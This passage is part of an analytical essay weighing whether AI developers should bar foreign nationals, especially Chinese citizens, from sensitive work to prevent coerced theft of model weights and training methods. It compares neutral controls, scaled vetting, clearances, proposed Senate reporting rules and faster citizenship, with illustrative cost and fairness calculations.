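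Another reply is that the company can hire and train citizens. If the slowdown starts at 10% and shrinks by two points a year, it disappears after five years, and the company loses 3.6 months in that time instead of six. The required cut then falls from 20 points a year to 12, and exclusion would roughly break even in the example without controls, even if the state redirected its approaches.

There may not be enough citizens to hire. Only 18% of top-tier AI researchers in 2022 came from the United States, according to ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, and The Economist's figure for 2025 was 12%. Training more would be slow, since a doctorate takes about five years. A company could pay more to hire citizens away from its American competitors, but those competitors would then have too few. Many researchers who will become citizens are also still foreign nationals. CSET reports that about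 74% of foreign-born graduates from top AI doctoral programmes planned to seek permanent residence or citizenship.

Advocates can also question the six-month estimate of the loss from a theft. If a theft would hand a rival government a lasting military advantage, it might be as bad as losing five years of progress. Exclusion would then need to cut the chance of theft by only 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. It could do so even at a company with good controls, where the cut is about 1.5 to 2.5 points. This position is coherent, but it depends entirely on the size of the loss, and someone who thinks rivals would catch up within a year anyway will reject it.

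### When researchers join a rival

If the excluded researchers moved to another American company, they could recover part of the lost progress for the country, though not for their old employer. If they recovered half, the national loss would be 0.6 months a year and the required cut would be 10 points. A government might therefore favour a bar at one company that the company itself would reject. If every American developer adopted the same bar, the excluded researchers could not recover any of the lost progress in this way.

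If excluded researchers join a foreign rival, the lead shrinks further because the rival gains their work. An extra 5% for the rival raises the required cut from 20 points to 30. A researcher who returns to China also takes the methods she remembers, so dismissing her to prevent a leak can cause one. A company that never hires her avoids that risk but still loses her work.

A few departures can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI there in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and American start-ups now build on its Kimi models. The Hoover Institution studied 356 researchers credited on papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China.

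But over half of the 356 had never worked or studied at an institution outside China. The Economist also reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. China can evidently build strong models without returnees, which makes it less likely that a few dozen excluded researchers would speed up the whole country's progress by 5%. They could speed up a single company's progress by that much, especially if one of them founded it.

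### What controls on everyone cost

Neutral measures also slow research. An engineer who needs a second person's approval has to wait for it, and one who can reach the weights only through an interface can't run some experiments. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much this slows an AI developer.

The same break-even test can show how much slowing would be acceptable. In the running example, good controls on weights cut the yearly chance of theft from 28% to 3%. If a theft is as bad as losing six months of progress, that cut is worth about 1.5 months a year. The controls are therefore worthwhile as long as they slow the company by less than about 12%. That limit is easy to meet if most researchers rarely need the weights, but careless controls could exceed it.

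Neutral measures are much less worthwhile for methods that researchers remember. If controls lower the chance only from 28% to 23%, they save about 0.3 months a year, so they are worthwhile only if they slow the company by less than about 2.5%. Dividing a training method among people who can't discuss it could easily slow the company by more than that. A company might then do better to restrict a few roles than to divide the work of all 200 researchers, provided the restriction removed the people most likely to yield to coercion.

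Some researchers will leave rather than work under strict controls, probably for a competitor with fewer restrictions. If 4% of the 200 left for this reason each year, the company would lose eight people annually. The risk is greatest for a company that tightens its rules alone. A common standard across American developers would leave staff with fewer alternatives, although they could still move to a start-up, a university or a foreign company.

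Questions about foreign contacts can also change the behaviour of people who have done nothing wrong. Physics Today describes a Chinese-born professor who stopped publishing with colleagues at Chinese institutions, and an American scientist of non-Chinese background who no longer answers emails from China for fear of being "flagged as a risk". An AI developer may not mind losing those contacts, since it wants its staff to be discreet, but it would have a problem if the same fear stopped an employee from reporting that the police had visited her father.

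Family support and confidential reporting take up little research time, since their main costs are lawyers, security staff and help with moving relatives. Access controls take up more, but a company that excluded foreign researchers would still need them, so it would lose that time as well as the excluded researchers' work.

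## What fairness costs each side accepts

A nationality rule could protect a company with an acceptable loss of research and still be unfair to the people it excludes. The usual objection is that it burdens a researcher for what a foreign government might do to her, not for anything she has done.

The objection to excluding researchers by nationality can't just be that they didn't create the risk, because employers often act on risks that people didn't create. An airline may ground a pilot with a heart condition, and few would say that it wrongs him. But a doctor has examined that pilot's heart, and nobody attacked him to cause the condition. A company that excludes a researcher because of her nationality may have examined nothing else about her, and she poses a risk only because a government might coerce her.

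The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts by defining discrimination neutrally, as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. A nationality rule fits this definition even if the excluded researcher soon finds a better-paid job, since she has still lost the first one. But some discrimination in this sense is permissible, so critics of the rule need to explain what makes it wrong.

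### Respect and individual treatment

A hypothetical engineer at an AI developer in San Francisco is a Chinese citizen whose parents live in Wuhan. Last week the police there told her parents that she should be more helpful, and she reported this to her employer the next morning.

Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows disrespect for the personhood of the people it disfavours. On this view, a decision-maker has to find out what a person's interests are and give them the same weight as anyone else's. The company could do this and still move the engineer to other work. It would fail to do this if it chose a passport rule because passports are easy to check and foreign staff rarely complain.

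A second account concerns the duty to treat people as individuals. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that this requires taking account of the choices by which a person has shaped her life, where the evidence is relevant and reasonably available, and leaving room for her to choose differently in future. The company may still use group statistics, such as evidence that Chinese citizens face more pressure than Canadians, as long as it also gives due weight to what it knows about the engineer. If it barred Chinese citizens, it would disregard the fact that she reported the police visit within a day, which is probably the best available evidence of how she responds to pressure.

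Advocates of the bar reasonably reply that coercion works on people of good character. An honest engineer may still give in if the state arrests her father, so her record predicts less than it would if the worry were greed, though it still predicts something. In the running example, 75% of the nationals whom the state approaches refuse, and a company that treats them all as certain to yield disregards their choices.

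Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* describes a simpler test from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, under which an employer treats someone as an individual if it uses all the relevant information reasonably available to it, statistical or not. A company that looks only at passports when it could also ask about relatives fails this test, but one that asks, listens and then removes everyone with parents in Wuhan passes. Eidelson objects that the test reduces a particular kind of wrong to a breach of a general duty to use evidence carefully.

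Munch and Knudsen object to Eidelson's theory. Someone who wrongly locks you up disregards your autonomy but may know exactly who you are. Similarly, the company could study every detail of the engineer's life and still wrong her. Individual review therefore addresses one complaint against a restriction, but not all of them.

Their own theory is that treating someone as an individual means noticing what she believes, wants and intends. A category such as Chinese nationals has no intentions, although belonging to it can explain the pressures on a person. The senators who wrote to the Energy Department missed this distinction when they described Chinese nationals as people who will hand over everything they know. Beijing's power over the engineer's parents is a fact about her situation, but it doesn't establish what she will do.

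### Making an injustice worse

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gives the account that fits coercion most closely. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she imagines a woman named Amy whose partner abuses her. Abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more for life insurance. The insurer didn't cause the abuse, but it uses the abuse as a reason to charge her more, which adds a financial harm to the physical one. Hellman calls this compounding an injustice and considers it a significant moral reason against the higher price.

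If the company removes the engineer because the police visited her parents, it treats her the way the insurer treats Amy. The police have wronged the family, and now she loses her work as well.

Hellman's principle concerns injustices that have already happened, so it fits less well when nobody has threatened the family. A critic could say that a state wrongs all its citizens by keeping the power to punish their relatives, but this stretches her idea. The principle therefore counts more clearly against removing someone who reports a threat than against barring people before any threat has been made. It also counts against exposure-based screening when the employer responds by taking people off projects, because the employer's reason is then the state's hold over a family.

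Hellman accepts that other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound injustice. For example, someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner is violent because he was abused as a child. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, argues that her formulation has several problems and needs amending. But the comparison with Amy does not depend on the exact formulation, and it suggests the remedy Hellman proposes, which is for insurers to charge everyone slightly more. An insurer that did this alone might lose customers to its rivals, so she thinks a law may be necessary.

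Controls on all staff spread the burden of coercion much as an insurer spreads a loss among its customers, and a common standard would keep a careful developer from losing people to a lax one. The comparison fails for training methods that researchers remember, because making everyone share the harm of a stolen method doesn't reduce that harm.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination can wrong people by restricting their freedom, because it forces them to treat a trait as a drawback in every decision they make. A nationality rule might make the engineer consider her passport whenever she thinks about a promotion, while exposure-based screening might make her weigh each call to her mother. Moreau doesn't think people have a right to this freedom where it would unduly set back others' interests, so under her theory, too, the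 answer depends on how much is at stake.

### What high stakes can justify

A nationality rule mostly excludes people who would never have given in to coercion. In the running example, each national has about a 1% chance of giving in each year, so about 90% would work for ten years without giving in.

Even so, a small chance of a very large loss can justify a serious burden. Suppose controls limit a coerced insider's chance of success to 5% and one theft would cost $100 billion. Each national then adds an expected loss of $50 million a year, compared with $5 million for each non-national. Someone who believes a theft would cost that much isn't prejudiced merely for taking the difference seriously.

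The defence is stronger if the burden is modest. *Differences that Make a Difference* argues that a list of forbidden traits doesn't explain when discrimination is wrong, and that the test should be whether a rule imposes unreasonable burdens. Moving a few people to equally good jobs might pass that test, but dismissing someone whose visa depends on her job probably wouldn't, since she may then have to return to the state that threatens her.

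Arguments from group risk have also supported practices that many people reject. Lever discusses police use of crime statistics to justify stop-and-search measures that mainly target young black men and other minorities. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let generalisations about groups excuse otherwise illegal discrimination, although *Statistical Discrimination* (Starr, 2023) finds that discrimination based on such generalisations remains pervasive. A stolen frontier model could do far more harm than a street crime, but the rates at AI developers are also much less certain, as the evidence on convictions showed.

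Advocates can point out that states already reserve some jobs for citizens, such as diplomatic posts and those requiring Top Secret clearance, which shows that many countries don't treat every citizenship rule as an insult. But diplomatic posts are reserved partly because diplomats represent their country, which engineers at private companies don't do. These rules also usually treat Canadian and Chinese applicants alike and admit both once they naturalise, so they are a better precedent for a citizens-only rule than for a bar on one country's nationals.

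### Whether losing access protects the researcher

Some advocates argue that a restriction is good for the people it covers because it may protect their families. A state has little reason to threaten a researcher's parents if she can't access anything useful.

Losing access protects a researcher from coercion only if the state believes she has lost it. A nationality rule has an advantage because it is public and simple. An intelligence service that knows a company keeps all Chinese citizens away from its weights doesn't have to threaten anyone to find out whether they have access. But a company can also announce that no one person can copy the weights. If the service believes this, the limit protects every employee, including those a nationality rule wouldn't cover.

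Limits on everyone give much less protection to secrets that people remember, since someone has to know the method. A nationality rule could keep an engineer whom a state might coerce from learning it. Removing her later wouldn't help much, because the state can still demand that she reveal what she remembers or name the colleagues who replaced her.

A nationality rule may also move the danger to other families. In the running example, 15 of the 150 researchers who aren't nationals have a parent or sibling in the coercing state, and each has a 1% chance of being approached in a year. If the company excludes the 50 nationals and the state directs the two approaches it would have made to them at these 15 instead, each one's chance rises to about 14%, more than three times the risk the nationals faced before.

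Consent is a further problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "paternalistic discrimination", in which someone imposes a supposed benefit on people because of a trait, without their agreement, for example by banning women from dangerous jobs. One explanation of why this is wrong is that it takes away people's authority over their own affairs. The engineer's case differs in that her parents would bear much of the harm, and she can't accept it on their behalf. She still knows them and their situation far better than the company does.

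If the company wants to protect the researcher, it can offer her a transfer at the same pay and let her decide. If it moves her against her will, it is protecting itself and should defend the rule as self-protection.

### The burdens of neutral measures

Neutral measures also impose unfair burdens. Questions about foreign relatives, the most obvious example, fall mainly on immigrants. Philosophers call it indirect discrimination when a rule disadvantages a group without mentioning it.

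In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that justice concerns individuals, while indirect discrimination is judged by group averages, which leave out differences within each group. Screening for relatives does reflect such differences, since it spares nationals who have no close family in the coercing state. He also argues that a disadvantage in one area isn't unjust if people's overall benefits and burdens are fairly distributed. This is a better defence of screening when a well-paid engineer has to answer a few questions than when she loses her right to stay in the country.

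Eidelson's theory gives a different reason to ask. He argues that ignoring a person's race can lead to a mistaken view of her character, because race affects how one should read the other evidence. The same can be true of family circumstances. A manager who doesn't know about the engineer's parents might read her refusal to speak at a public conference as a lack of commitment.

A company that records where every employee's parents live creates a new risk, because a state's hackers could use the list to find relatives to threaten. Those relatives never agreed to be listed. Fairness to them requires the company to collect little information, protect it well and delete it when the employee leaves.

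Universal monitoring has the opposite problem of burdening people who have no exposure. In the running example, 145 of the 200 researchers have no parent or sibling in the coercing state, but the company would log their work too. This is easier to defend, since the same logs help catch bribed insiders and stolen passwords, and the burden on each person is small. Monitoring becomes harder to defend if the company extends it to private messages or travel.

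The most serious drawback of neutral measures is that they may leave people in danger. Some families may suffer because a company kept a researcher whom a nationality rule would have made useless to the state. The company benefits from her work, while her parents bear much of the risk. Defenders of neutral measures should admit this, and it gives them a strong reason to warn candidates before they take the job.

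### Whether exclusion discourages reporting

Defenders of neutral measures worry that a nationality rule would make people hide threats. Their argument is strongest when reporting a threat leads to exclusion, because an engineer who will lose her project if she mentions that police have visited her parents has an obvious reason to keep quiet. But exposure-based screening can create this problem as easily as a nationality rule, since the problem comes from how a company responds to reports. A bar on nationals doesn't directly penalise disclosure, because the company already knows their citizenship. A Chinese citizen who works outside the restricted team has no access there to lose by reporting.

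The indirect effect would mostly be on people the rule doesn't cover. A naturalised engineer or a permanent resident might fear that the company will extend the rule to her if she reveals a threat to her parents.

The closest evidence is about fear in general. The surveys of scientists of Chinese descent found that many felt unsafe and some avoided federal grants. This makes it plausible that researchers would stay silent about threats, but avoiding a grant differs greatly from hiding a police visit. A company could compare the number of reports before and after it adopted a rule, though a drop might mean that the state had approached fewer people.

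In the running example, about 0.65 people yield each year when the company employs everyone. If it excludes the nationals and the state redirects its approaches, the figure falls to 0.35, because 10% of the 3.5 people approached yield. Mistrust would cancel this benefit if it raised that 10% to about 19%. If the state instead gives up the blocked approaches, the rate would have to reach 43%. This feedback can therefore erase the benefit of a nationality rule if the state finds substitutes easily, but it's unlikely to do so alone if the state doesn't.

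### From passport to surname

A rule's fairness also depends on which trait it uses. In employment rules, citizenship and nationality usually mean the same legal status, but in ordinary speech nationality can also mean ancestry.

| Ground | Connection with the state's leverage | Can the person change it? | People it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship or nationality | Direct for passports; only suggests relatives there | Sometimes, often after years | Nationals with no ties left; naturalised Americans with parents there |
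| Birthplace | Only suggests relatives there | No | People whose whole family has left |
| Ethnicity | None by itself | No | People whose families left generations ago |
| Close relatives there | Direct | Only if the relatives can and will move | People whom the state can press in other ways |

Citizenship is easier to justify as a criterion than birthplace or ethnicity, because it gives the state power over the person. But people who apply a citizenship rule may start to use the other traits as clues to citizenship. Munch and Knudsen describe a college admissions officer who rejects an applicant named Muhammad because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. Similarly, a hiring manager who has to keep Chinese citizens off a team could pass over an American because of the surname Chen, even if that person's grandparents were born in Ohio.

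The manager's mistake would not excuse him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone can discriminate on the basis of a trait the victim doesn't have. An employer can also discriminate racially by firing a white employee for being married to a Black person. A citizenship rule could similarly lead managers to distrust an American with a Chinese spouse.

A legal category can spread, as it did when General Motors extended its export checks to permanent residents. A company can reduce this risk by having one trained office check citizenship and tell managers only who may work on what. Neutral wording doesn't remove the risk, since the NIH investigations still affected Asian scientists disproportionately.

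### The least unfair restriction

A company or government that still wants a nationality restriction can make it less unfair. It should first show that the restriction is necessary. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) draws on a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court struck down a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs at a paper company. The court made an exception for effects that "safety and efficiency require". An AI developer could use the same standard. If it can protect a secret by requiring a second person's approval, safety doesn't require it to exclude anyone by nationality.

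The restriction should also be narrow. It might cover the people who know a complete training method, but not everyone in their department. The company should offer the people the restriction excludes work of similar pay and standing, especially if their visas depend on their jobs.

Before the restriction takes effect, someone should review each case. The reviewer should consider where the person's relatives live, how she has handled pressure and whether help for her family would reduce the risk. The reviewer must also be able to grant access, since a review that never clears anyone only delays the exclusion.

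A researcher should be able to know the reasons for a decision against her and appeal to someone who didn't make it. If some of those reasons come from secret intelligence, a lawyer with a security clearance could examine them for her, which is worse than seeing them herself but better than nothing.

Whether a company compensates the researchers it excludes is a useful test of how seriously it takes its own argument. If one theft would cost $100 billion, each exclusion is worth tens of millions of dollars a year even with good controls, and the company can afford to keep paying an excluded researcher $2 million a year. If one theft would cost $1 billion, each exclusion is worth at most $500,000 a year. Full pay would then cost the company more than it gains, so the rule would make sense for the company only if the researcher bore most of the cost.

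Finally, the restriction should expire on a fixed date unless the company can justify it again. By then the state may no longer be able to coerce the person, or the training method the restriction protects may be public or out of date.

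## Arrangements between neutrality and exclusion

Several compromises exist between treating everyone identically and barring one country's nationals. They include vetting people more closely as their access grows, involving the government, and restricting only a few jobs for a few years.

A hypothetical case can show how these arrangements differ. A Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa has worked for three years at a frontier developer in San Francisco. Her parents live in Wuhan. She calls them every Sunday and flies home once a year, and as far as she knows, nobody has threatened them. The company now offers her a job on the small team that can approve copies of its model weights.

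### Vetting scaled to access

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel proposed in Just Security in July 2026 that AI developers adapt the technology control plan, which defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades. Such a plan is an employer's written procedures governing who may access export-controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

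The company decides how closely to vet each foreign employee. For most, it checks only their immigration status and government watchlists. For people who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, it reviews their contacts with certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards fill in a detailed questionnaire about matters such as foreign influence and money troubles, and the company keeps vetting them after they start.

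Scaling the effort this way saves a lot of work. Suppose a basic check takes one hour, a contacts review 10 hours and a full review 40 hours. A company with 200 researchers would need 950 hours if 150 had only the basic check, 40 had the contacts review and 10 had the full review, compared with 8,000 hours if everyone had the full review.

The model for the contacts review is section 126.18 of the arms-export rules, under which nationality alone doesn't prohibit access. The section only lets a foreign company or government that already has permission to hold unclassified American defence articles share them with its own employees of other nationalities, so an American developer can't rely on it to show technical data to a Chinese engineer in California. It also creates a presumption that an employee with substantive contacts in a prohibited country, such as China, might pass the material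 on. Khawam and Schnabel cite the section as a model, not as legal authority, but it is stricter towards people with Chinese ties than their article suggests.

The researcher would get the full review, because she could help release the weights. Her Sunday calls are continuing contact with Chinese nationals, so a literal reading of the test would count them against her. Khawam and Schnabel want the outcome to depend on contacts and conduct, but they don't say how much contact is too much. A cautious company could turn her down. Another could hire her on conditions, such as never approving a copy together with someone who also has family in China, and meeting her parents in a third country instead of flying home. She and the company can reduce the risk from her trips, although her parents would need permission to leave.

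The proposal's main weakness is that it examines only foreign persons. A naturalised colleague whose parents live on the same street in Wuhan would not have to answer the questions. The draft SL5 standard, by contrast, requires everyone at the higher access levels to report foreign contacts. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family between 2025 and October 2026, according to Mint's *As AI race heats up, so does battle for talent* (2026). A review limited to foreign persons would not have covered him, because he was a permanent resident. A rule like the SL5 standard's would have required him to report the messages if he had higher-level access, though he might not have complied.

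### The clearance model

A developer could instead copy the system the US government uses to decide who can see classified information. That system applies the National Security Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4), a set of 13 guidelines that also govern access to nuclear material, according to the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017). Guideline B, on foreign influence, is the most relevant to coercion.

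In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*, the judge (Foreman, 2026) weighed family ties and denied a clearance to a 35-year-old American who wanted to work as a linguist for a US defence contractor. He had fled Iraq after a militia threatened him, come to the United States as a refugee and become a citizen in 2019. In 2023 he moved back to Iraq with his wife and children. His parents, brother, sister and parents-in-law were all Iraqi citizens living there.

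Once the government establishes that a contact creates a heightened risk of pressure, the applicant must show why it shouldn't count against him. Guideline B gives him three main ways to do so:

- The relatives, their work and their country make it unlikely that he will have to choose between them and the United States.
- His sense of obligation to them is minimal, or his ties to the United States are so deep that he would put its interests first.
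- His contact with them is casual and infrequent.

The last of these rarely helps with close family, because judges presume that contact with an immediate relative isn't casual. Applicants with family in a hostile country face what Foreman calls a "very heavy burden of persuasion". He applied that burden to Iraq as well, because powerful groups there target Americans, though the state may not be hostile. He found the man too vulnerable to pressure on his family and denied the clearance without questioning his loyalty.

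The denial fits what is known about coercion because it rests on the relatives' situation rather than the applicant's character. Guideline C, on foreign preference, doesn't disqualify dual citizens unless there is evidence of a conflict with American interests or an attempt to hide something. Foreman found no concern under that guideline, although the applicant was a dual citizen who lived in Iraq.

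The researcher wouldn't get as far as Guideline B, because Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, limits clearances to US citizens whose history indicates loyalty to the United States. Citizenship serves partly as a sign of allegiance. It is sensible to want allegiance in people who handle state secrets, but it is little protection against coercion.

As an exception, the order lets an agency with a compelling reason give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project. The agency must be able to investigate the previous ten years of the person's life, and it can't show them anything that the government wouldn't release to their country of citizenship. Under this rule, a British specialist could see a good deal, but a Chinese citizen could see almost nothing because of her nationality, however long she had lived in California.

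If the researcher became an American citizen, she could apply, but she would face the heavy burden because of her parents. She would have a better case than the linguist, since she lives and works in the United States and has no children in danger. But the Supreme Court has said that clearance decisions should err "on the side of denials", and a company that took the same approach would turn away most people with close family in China.

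The clearance process can also be too slow. The linguist applied in September 2023, received the government's statement of concerns in August 2025 and got his decision in February 2026. Contested cases take longer than most, but an AI developer that waited two and a half years would have replaced the model whose weights the job was meant to protect. The process can miss people too. James Fondren, the defence official who sold secrets to China, regained a Top Secret clearance despite his emails with a Chinese contact.

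### Government help with vetting

A company that does its own vetting doesn't know which researchers a foreign intelligence service is interested in, but a domestic one might. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies to protect the companies' technology. These partnerships may include help with personnel vetting.

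The memorandum specifies nothing more about vetting. It contains no nationality rule and no criteria for judging anyone, and it doesn't say whether an agency would give the company facts, a recommendation or a decision. As worded, it lets the company choose whom to employ and decline the help altogether. It provides no appeal for an employee who loses a job after an agency's advice, since it states that it creates no enforceable rights. It also calls for a classified annex, so outsiders may never see some of the detail.

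The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop the partnerships. Four days after the deadline, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary and the budget director. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, he asked the Pentagon to find out what counterintelligence measures AI developers already have, which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access. He also asked which Pentagon offices are responsible for countering insider threats. Such basic questions suggest either that the partnerships had made little progress or that a senator who follows the subject closely had not heard about them.

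An agency's check would help most if it found something. If officials knew that an intelligence officer had visited the researcher's parents, the company could warn her and offer support before she took the job. A clean result is much less useful. Suppose the state approaches 4% of people like her in a year, as in the running example, and American intelligence would detect one approach in ten. A clean check then lowers the chance that the state has approached her in the past year from 4% to about 3.6%.

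The arrangement could also hide a ban based on nationality. Shortly before the memorandum appeared, officials had suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models. If an agency advised against every Chinese citizen without giving reasons, the company might follow the advice without adopting a rule that anyone could challenge. A company could guard against this by asking the agency to state which kind of exposure led to each recommendation, even if the intelligence behind it stays secret.

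### Reporting to the Pentagon

Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed that the government instead monitor how companies handle the risk, without judging individual employees. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, S. 5601, would cover companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), to be covered, a company must also have spent $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did.

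Covered companies would report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of their weights, and would disclose suspected espionage or sabotage. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that they would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to the weights. They would certify every 90 days that the information is still accurate, and report acute risks to national security within 72 hours.

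No published account of the bill mentions a nationality rule, and the bill would leave the decision about the researcher's job to her employer. The company could hire her and report the hire. But neutral wording doesn't determine how officials would use the reports. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks connects the reporting requirement with concern about Chinese nationals. A Pentagon official who sees a Chinese name on the access list could complain privately to the company, and a company that wants its contract renewed might reassign her without being ordered to.

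The 72-hour deadline creates a problem for people under threat. If police visit the researcher's parents and she tells her employer, the company may have to decide within three days whether this is an acute national security risk. If it reports the visit, the defence secretary has seven days to inform two congressional committees. She might reasonably worry about a leak, since the handler's main threat is that her family will suffer if she tells the authorities. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by accepting first reports without names. It should also protect the access lists, because a foreign service could use them to identify whom to approach.

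The bill would do little about developers that neither hold nor want large Pentagon contracts. But it would give the government information about whether vetting works, which nobody outside the companies now has.

Jackson (2026) proposed a milder version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, an amendment to the House defence bill. It would have the Pentagon identify the roles and systems that need extra protection and issue guidance based on the sensitivity of each person's access. Companies could ignore the guidance, and because it would be voluntary, a company that barred permanent residents couldn't cite it as a defence against a discrimination claim.

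S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee after its introduction on 29 September. Banks has also worked on reporting rules through the annual defence bill, but that bill has moved slowly. Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* (2026) reports that a vote to move towards debating the Senate's version failed by 50 to 46 in July.

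### Faster citizenship

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI called in April for an accelerated path to citizenship for the foreign researchers whom AI companies hire, according to Infobae. As reported, she didn't specify who would qualify or who would choose them. Existing law has a much smaller version of this, which lets the government waive the usual residence requirements for up to five people a year who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence.

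Citizenship would remove some of the pressure on the researcher. The Chinese government could no longer threaten her right to work by refusing to renew her passport, and she couldn't lose her visa by losing her job. Citizenship would also make it easier for her to report the pressure. An American who admits to an early favour for an intelligence service might face prosecution, but not deportation to the country that threatened her. This is probably the best security argument for the proposal.

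But her parents in Wuhan would be no safer. If people with close relatives in the coercing state yield 29% of the time whatever their citizenship, as in the earlier illustration, naturalizing doesn't change her chance of yielding. The Iraqi-born linguist had been a citizen for more than six years when Foreman found him too vulnerable to pressure on his family. His American citizenship had even added to the danger, since he told his children not to reveal theirs in Iraq.

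Citizenship could help the parents indirectly. An adult citizen can sponsor her parents for permanent residence without waiting for a place under an annual quota, while a green-card holder can't sponsor them. If they moved to California, and she had no other close relatives in China, her chance of yielding in the same illustration would be 8%. But China would have to let them leave, and they would have to want to go. Siblings are harder to bring, because they can wait well over a decade for a visa. A fast track designed for security would therefore process the family's applications together with the researcher's.

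The proposal also weakens every restriction that depends on citizenship. The day after her citizenship ceremony, the researcher would no longer be a foreign person under export law and could take a job reserved for Americans. Advocates of nationality restrictions have good reason to object, because the restrictions would stop applying to her before the leverage over her was gone. A company that screens for exposure to coercion would avoid this problem, since it would ask about her parents both before and after she became a citizen.

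Choosing people by their importance also carries a risk. If only staff with access to the weights qualified, a foreign service could identify them by their unusually quick naturalisation. Admitting a wider group of researchers would make that signal less useful.

### A few roles for a fixed term

The case for restrictions is strongest for jobs where controls can't yet limit what an employee could do. A restriction could cover only those jobs and expire on a set date. Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal of this kind for AI developers. The closest proposals restrict access to whole sites. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill under which national laboratories would lose intelligence funding unless they restricted access for nationals of designated countries.

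A company knows its own jobs best, but if it chose which ones to restrict, it would be acting without a legal requirement and would risk discrimination claims. Congress could authorise the restriction and let an agency approve each company's list of jobs. The list should describe what a person in each job can do, such as release the weights or change the logs, because job titles change quickly and managers can apply them loosely.

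The running example shows when such a restriction stops being useful. Suppose three nationals of the coercing state hold these jobs, and each has about a 1% chance of yielding to coercion in a year.

| What the job gives access to | Chance of success after yielding | Successes a year from the three nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, before good controls | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Weights, with good controls | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
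| Methods in memory, with good controls | 0.4 | 0.012 |

The state would probably approach people in these jobs more often than others, which would raise all three figures without changing how they compare. For model weights, good controls remove nine-tenths of what the restriction could prevent, so the restriction should end when the controls are working. A fixed end date could come too early. If the restriction lasts two years and the controls take three, the company is exposed for a year. But a restriction that lasts until the controls are ready gives the company a reason to delay them. Congress could set a final date and require the company to show progress on the controls each year.

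The figure hardly falls for methods that people remember, so advocates could argue for renewal every time the restriction came up, and a supposedly temporary rule could become permanent.

The researcher would not get the job during the term. She could keep her present work and apply again later, but by then a colleague would have two or three years of experience that she lacks. A green card would make her eligible if the restriction covered only foreign persons, but she would have to naturalise if it covered Chinese citizens.

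The table shows her situation through those changes. In every column, her parents live in Wuhan and are equally easy for a state to threaten.

| Arrangement | On a work visa | With a green card | As an American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of foreign persons, scaled to access | Full review | No review | No review |
| The same vetting for all staff | Full review | Full review | Full review |
| Clearance | Ineligible | Ineligible | Eligible, with a heavy burden |
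| Government help with vetting | Depends on the agency's criteria | Depends on the agency's criteria | Depends on the agency's criteria |
| Reporting under S. 5601 | Employer decides and reports | Employer decides and reports | Employer decides and reports |
| Role-limited bar on foreign persons | Excluded for the term | Eligible | Eligible |
| Role-limited bar on Chinese citizens | Excluded for the term | Excluded for the term | Eligible |

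Only two of these arrangements reliably take the researcher's parents into account: employer vetting of all staff and, once she is a citizen, the clearance process. Employer vetting is more practical for an AI developer because it can begin now and can lead to conditional access instead of a refusal.

### When screening becomes a bar

A company that vets everyone for exposure could still exclude nearly all Chinese citizens. Critics of screening are right to worry about this, but a difference in overall approval rates wouldn't prove that this had happened. To see why, suppose all 200 researchers in the running example, including the 55 with a parent or sibling in the coercing state, apply for sensitive access under one of three policies.

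| Group | People | Approved if the company weighs each case | Approved if it refuses everyone with relatives there | Approved if it distrusts nationals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationals with relatives there | 40 | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Others with relatives there | 15 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Nationals without relatives there | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Others without relatives there | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| All nationals | 50 | 34 (68%) | 10 (20%) | 6 (12%) |
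| All others | 150 | 144 (96%) | 135 (90%) | 147 (98%) |

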